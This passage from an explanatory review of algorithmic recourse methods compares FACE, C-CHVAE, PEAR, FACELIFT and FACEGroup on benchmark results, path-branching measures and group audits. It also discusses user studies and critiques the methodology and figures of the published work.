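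| Credit, neural network | C-CHVAE | 100% | 2.110 | 0.903 |

FACE's end points were closer to real records than C-CHVAE's in all four settings, and closer than those of the 2017 formula in three. But on Credit, people had to move about three times as far with FACE as with the 2017 formula. C-CHVAE moved people 2.8 to 5.5 times as far as FACE did and still left them farther from real records, which is surprising for a method meant to find dense regions.

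The distances cover only people for whom a method succeeded. On COMPAS with a neural network, the 2017 formula's average of 0.070 leaves out the 26% of people it couldn't help, while C-CHVAE's average includes everyone. People who are hard to help probably need larger changes, so leaving them out can improve a method's average.

The samples are also small. With 50 people, a rate of 84% means 42 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. FACE's two results on Credit differ by only two people.

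Ahmed and colleagues repeated the COMPAS tests with four random samples of people and described the variation as minor. But with the neural network, FACE's average success rate in these tests was 91% and its average distance was 0.123, compared with 84% and 0.073 in the main results. The gap in success rate was much larger for CFVAE, another latent-space method, which succeeded for 38% of people in the main results and 77% in the repeated tests. The standard deviation in the repeated tests was only 3 percentage points, so the choice of people is unlikely to explain this gap, and something else probably changed between the runs. They cite the 38% as evidence that many methods struggle with complex models, but that conclusion now looks doubtful for CFVAE.

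They also tried to reproduce each method's published results. For CFVAE, all 32 figures they compared came within 15% of the originals, but only 36 of 72 did for ROAR. They had no original code or data for FACE, so they wrote their own version and checked it on a synthetic example. The benchmark has no FACE results for Adult or Boston Housing.

### Scores that ignore the route

Apart from running time, every measure in the main benchmark depends only on where a person starts and ends. The path through P and Q, the income-first path and a single jump to D would all get the same scores: a valid end point, a distance of 2.83, two changed features and the same distance to the nearest records. B would score better than D on distance and number of changed features, so a ranking that combined the measures could put B first.

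The benchmark's software collects only a counterfactual from each method, so it discards FACE's route before scoring. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that distances are only proxies for actionability. To compare paths, a benchmark would need to store every stop and run checks like those in the audit.

Discarding the route can also make a path method look worse than it is. In the tests of PEAR, the system that learns people's preferences, FACE found recourse for only 15% of people on Adult and 24% on GiveMeSomeCredit. Its plans had average costs of 397 and 327, more than two and a half times PEAR's. De Toni and colleagues treated FACE as a method that returns examples instead of sequences. They took its lowest-cost end point and made the changes in random order, although FACE had already found a route.

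In the toy case, this would turn the path through P and Q into two changes, each of 2 units. Half the time, income would come first and the applicant would go through B, which FACE's route avoids. Suppose, as in the earlier PEAR example, that each unit of training costs her 1 and each unit of income costs 3 − 0.5 × training. Raising income first costs 7 in total and raising training first costs 5, so a random order costs 6 on average. FACE's path costs 5 if the training in the step to Q comes before the extra income.

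The random order cannot explain FACE's low success rate, because making all the changes in any order leads to the same end point. A more likely cause is that De Toni and colleagues kept only 10% of the records to save memory and used a distance limit of 1, which could leave many people without a path. Ahmed and colleagues found much higher success rates on Credit. They trace that dataset to the same original source as GiveMeSomeCredit, though the two studies prepared the data differently. A fairer test of PEAR would have given FACE more records and calculated the cost of FACE's route stop by stop.

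Some recourse methods return only an end point. Sokol and colleagues compared two of them with path methods by using a separate algorithm to construct routes to their end points. The resulting scores depend partly on that algorithm, so it is better to report the quality of the end point and of the added route separately.

### Where routes branch

An applicant whose plans fall through needs to know how her path relates to the alternatives. Sokol and colleagues describe three properties that an audit of a single path would miss:

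- *Agency* is how many different end points she can still choose between as she moves along the path.
- *Loss of opportunity* is how many end points a step puts out of reach unless she can undo it.
- *Choice complexity* is how her choice of path affects the alternatives left to her. She keeps more of them if the paths share their early steps and branch late.

One way to find where two routes branch is to divide each into the same number of equally long pieces, then measure the distance from each point on the first route to the nearest point on the second. The routes branch where this distance first exceeds a threshold.

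In the toy case, the rules allow one route through P and Q to D and another through P and (2, 2) to (2, 3). Both include the step from A to P, which makes up 29% of the first route's length. With ten pieces, the method gives the shared part of the first route as 30% at a threshold of 0.2 and 40% at a threshold of 0.3. The builder should therefore choose a threshold that corresponds to a real difference in the applicant's life.

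Another measure, *direction difference*, adds up the gaps between matching points and can give early gaps more weight. It can distinguish paths that have the same end point. When each of the two audited paths has four pieces, the gaps between them are 1.31, 0.71, 0.15 and 0, so the paths differ most at the start. The measure doesn't show which path is better.

*Opportunity potential* measures how far a person can go towards one end point while still getting closer to another. For straight lines, it is

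l = (z_a · z_b) / (z_a · z_a), limited to values between 0 and 1

Here z_a and z_b are the changes needed to reach end points a and b. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would give a score of zero to end points in the same direction.) From A, the changes needed to reach B and D are (0, 2) and (2, 2). If the applicant heads for B, she gets closer to D the whole way, for a score of 1. If she heads for D, she gets closer to B for only half the way, for a score of 0.5. B looks like the more flexible target because the formula doesn't consider whether she can reach it.

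The version for graphs follows permitted links instead. It takes the lowest-cost path to one end point and finds the share of its cost that the person pays before she stops getting closer to the other. Take D and (2, 3) as the two end points, with the action costs from the section on ordering:

| Order of actions | Total cost | Cost before (2, 3) is out of reach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course, trainee job, raise | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
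| Course, raise, trainee job | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |

Taking the raise before the trainee job adds 1 to the path's cost but keeps both options available for longer. The published algorithm wouldn't show her this choice, since it scores only the lowest-cost path to each end point.

Sokol and colleagues built this measure into FACELIFT, an extension of FACE. FACELIFT finds the 5 or 10 nearest end points and returns the one with the highest opportunity potential. The table gives average results with five candidates:

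| Dataset | Distance: FACE | Distance: FACELIFT | Opportunity: FACE | Opportunity: FACELIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2.16 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Adult | 3.59 | 3.71 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Credit Default | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

FACELIFT's end points were only 3% to 16% farther away than FACE's, and their opportunity scores were two to three and a half times as high. Part of the difference in scores is expected, because FACELIFT chooses end points by the same score. The comparison also used different alternatives for each method. FACE's alternatives had to be at least one unit apart, while FACELIFT's were the candidates it had ranked lower. If those candidates were close together, a path towards one would also approach the others, and the person would have little real choice.

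The tests on these three datasets also had no rules about which features could change, so they couldn't show how often a step permanently rules out an option, such as by adding training that a person can't lose. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that more choice may overwhelm people and suggest grouping similar paths.

### Comparing what groups can reach

A graph search can leave people in sparse regions without a path, so an auditor should also check whether some groups have fewer options than others. *FACEGroup* does this with a graph like FACE's, in which a person's options are all the approved records she can reach. It then looks for a small set of end points that a whole group can share. Its measures include the number of end points needed to give everyone in the group an option and the distance the worst-placed member has to move.

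The main test used Adult and an XGBoost model. The women needed 9 end points and a largest distance of 0.93, while the men needed 12 and 1.04. Each group also split into subgroups with no links between them in the graph. Among both women and men, the subgroup labelled Black needed the most end points and the largest distance. These labels may contain a mistake, because about 85% of the people in Adult are White but none of the subgroups discussed has that label.

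The results don't show that favourable decisions are harder for men to get. The published percentages are consistent with a comparison of 65 women and 438 men, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with unusual circumstances. The distances needed to cover a quarter, half or three-quarters of each group differed by no more than 0.02 between women and men. A second table in the study lists the distances needed to cover everyone as 0.55 for women and 1.40 for men, which conflicts with the 0.93 and 1.04 above.

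The audit also excluded anyone with no reachable end point. Adult has roughly two women for every three men among people with low incomes, so a representative sample with 438 men would include nearly 300 women. If the researchers started with such a sample, the audit excluded most of the women because they had no path, and so missed the largest difference between the groups. An auditor should first report the share of each group with no path, then compare the paths of the rest.

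Even for people with a path, the audit measured the straight-line distance to the end point. Two people equally far from their end points would get the same score, even if one could get there in three ordinary steps and the other needed a long detour. *FACEGroup* leaves measures based on the path itself to future work. A builder could already compare groups by the hardest step, the lowest density and the number of steps in their paths.

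The study also compared FACEGroup with two other methods for groups, AReS and GLOBE-CE. On Adult, 16% of AReS's recommendations and 0.2% of GLOBE-CE's had at least one permitted link in the graph, compared with 100% for FACEGroup. The low scores suggest that the other methods often break the rules, but the 100% isn't evidence of quality, because FACEGroup chooses its end points from the same graph.

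### Studies with people

Most of the evidence so far comes from applying formulas to records. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) instead asked people to judge recommendations for 100 simulated users based on the Adult dataset. The annotators saw each user's features and preferences, along with unlabelled recommendations from COLS, which the study introduced, and from the integer program of Ustun and colleagues. Each user received three annotations, and the majority vote decided the result.

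The annotators found 60% of COLS's recommendations reasonable, compared with 33% of the integer program's. They agreed fairly well on which of the two they preferred, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is some evidence that people notice when advice takes a user's preferences into account. But the annotators were role-playing people whose preferences the researchers had made up, and nobody had to carry out the advice.

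Other researchers have studied how people choose a plan. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes a pilot study with a fictional money-lending task. The study compared a system that learns people's preferences with an interface that lets them explore options themselves. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Koh, Kim and Jo of how users experience tools for customising recourse. Such studies can show whether people understand an interface and like the plan they choose, but not whether they could follow that plan for 18 months.

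Standard scores may also miss what people care about. Participants in the user study mentioned in the first section objected to changing jobs and to making years of on-time payments. The distance between two sets of features doesn't measure either burden. Ahmed and colleagues argue that researchers need to involve people to judge mental effort, fairness and practicality. They cite *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024), an empirical study of the scores.

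None of the studies described here tested whether people prefer a path to an end point alone, or understand it better. Small and colleagues argue that planning several actions towards a goal is "well aligned with human thinking", and Sokol and colleagues make a similar argument based on research in psychology. Both arguments are plausible. A list of steps could help people plan, but it could also discourage them by showing how much work lies ahead.

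No known study follows people from a real refusal through the recommended steps to a new decision. De Toni and colleagues explain that it is hard to create a realistic situation in which participants feel a machine has treated them unfairly. Simulations avoid this difficulty by making assumptions about how people behave. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulated many people competing for favourable decisions over time and found that recourse was reliable only under very specific conditions. The researchers note that real behaviour is complex and not always rational, and plan to learn it from historical data.

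A lender could run the missing study by randomly assigning its refused applicants to receive either an end point or a full path. It would then record everyone's circumstances every six months, including those of people who give up. Suppose 20% of people with only an end point would get approval within 18 months, and a path would raise this to 30%. The lender would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking people at the start which steps they expect to find hardest would cost little more. The lender could then see whether their predictions, the density scores or the estimated costs best identify the steps where people stop.
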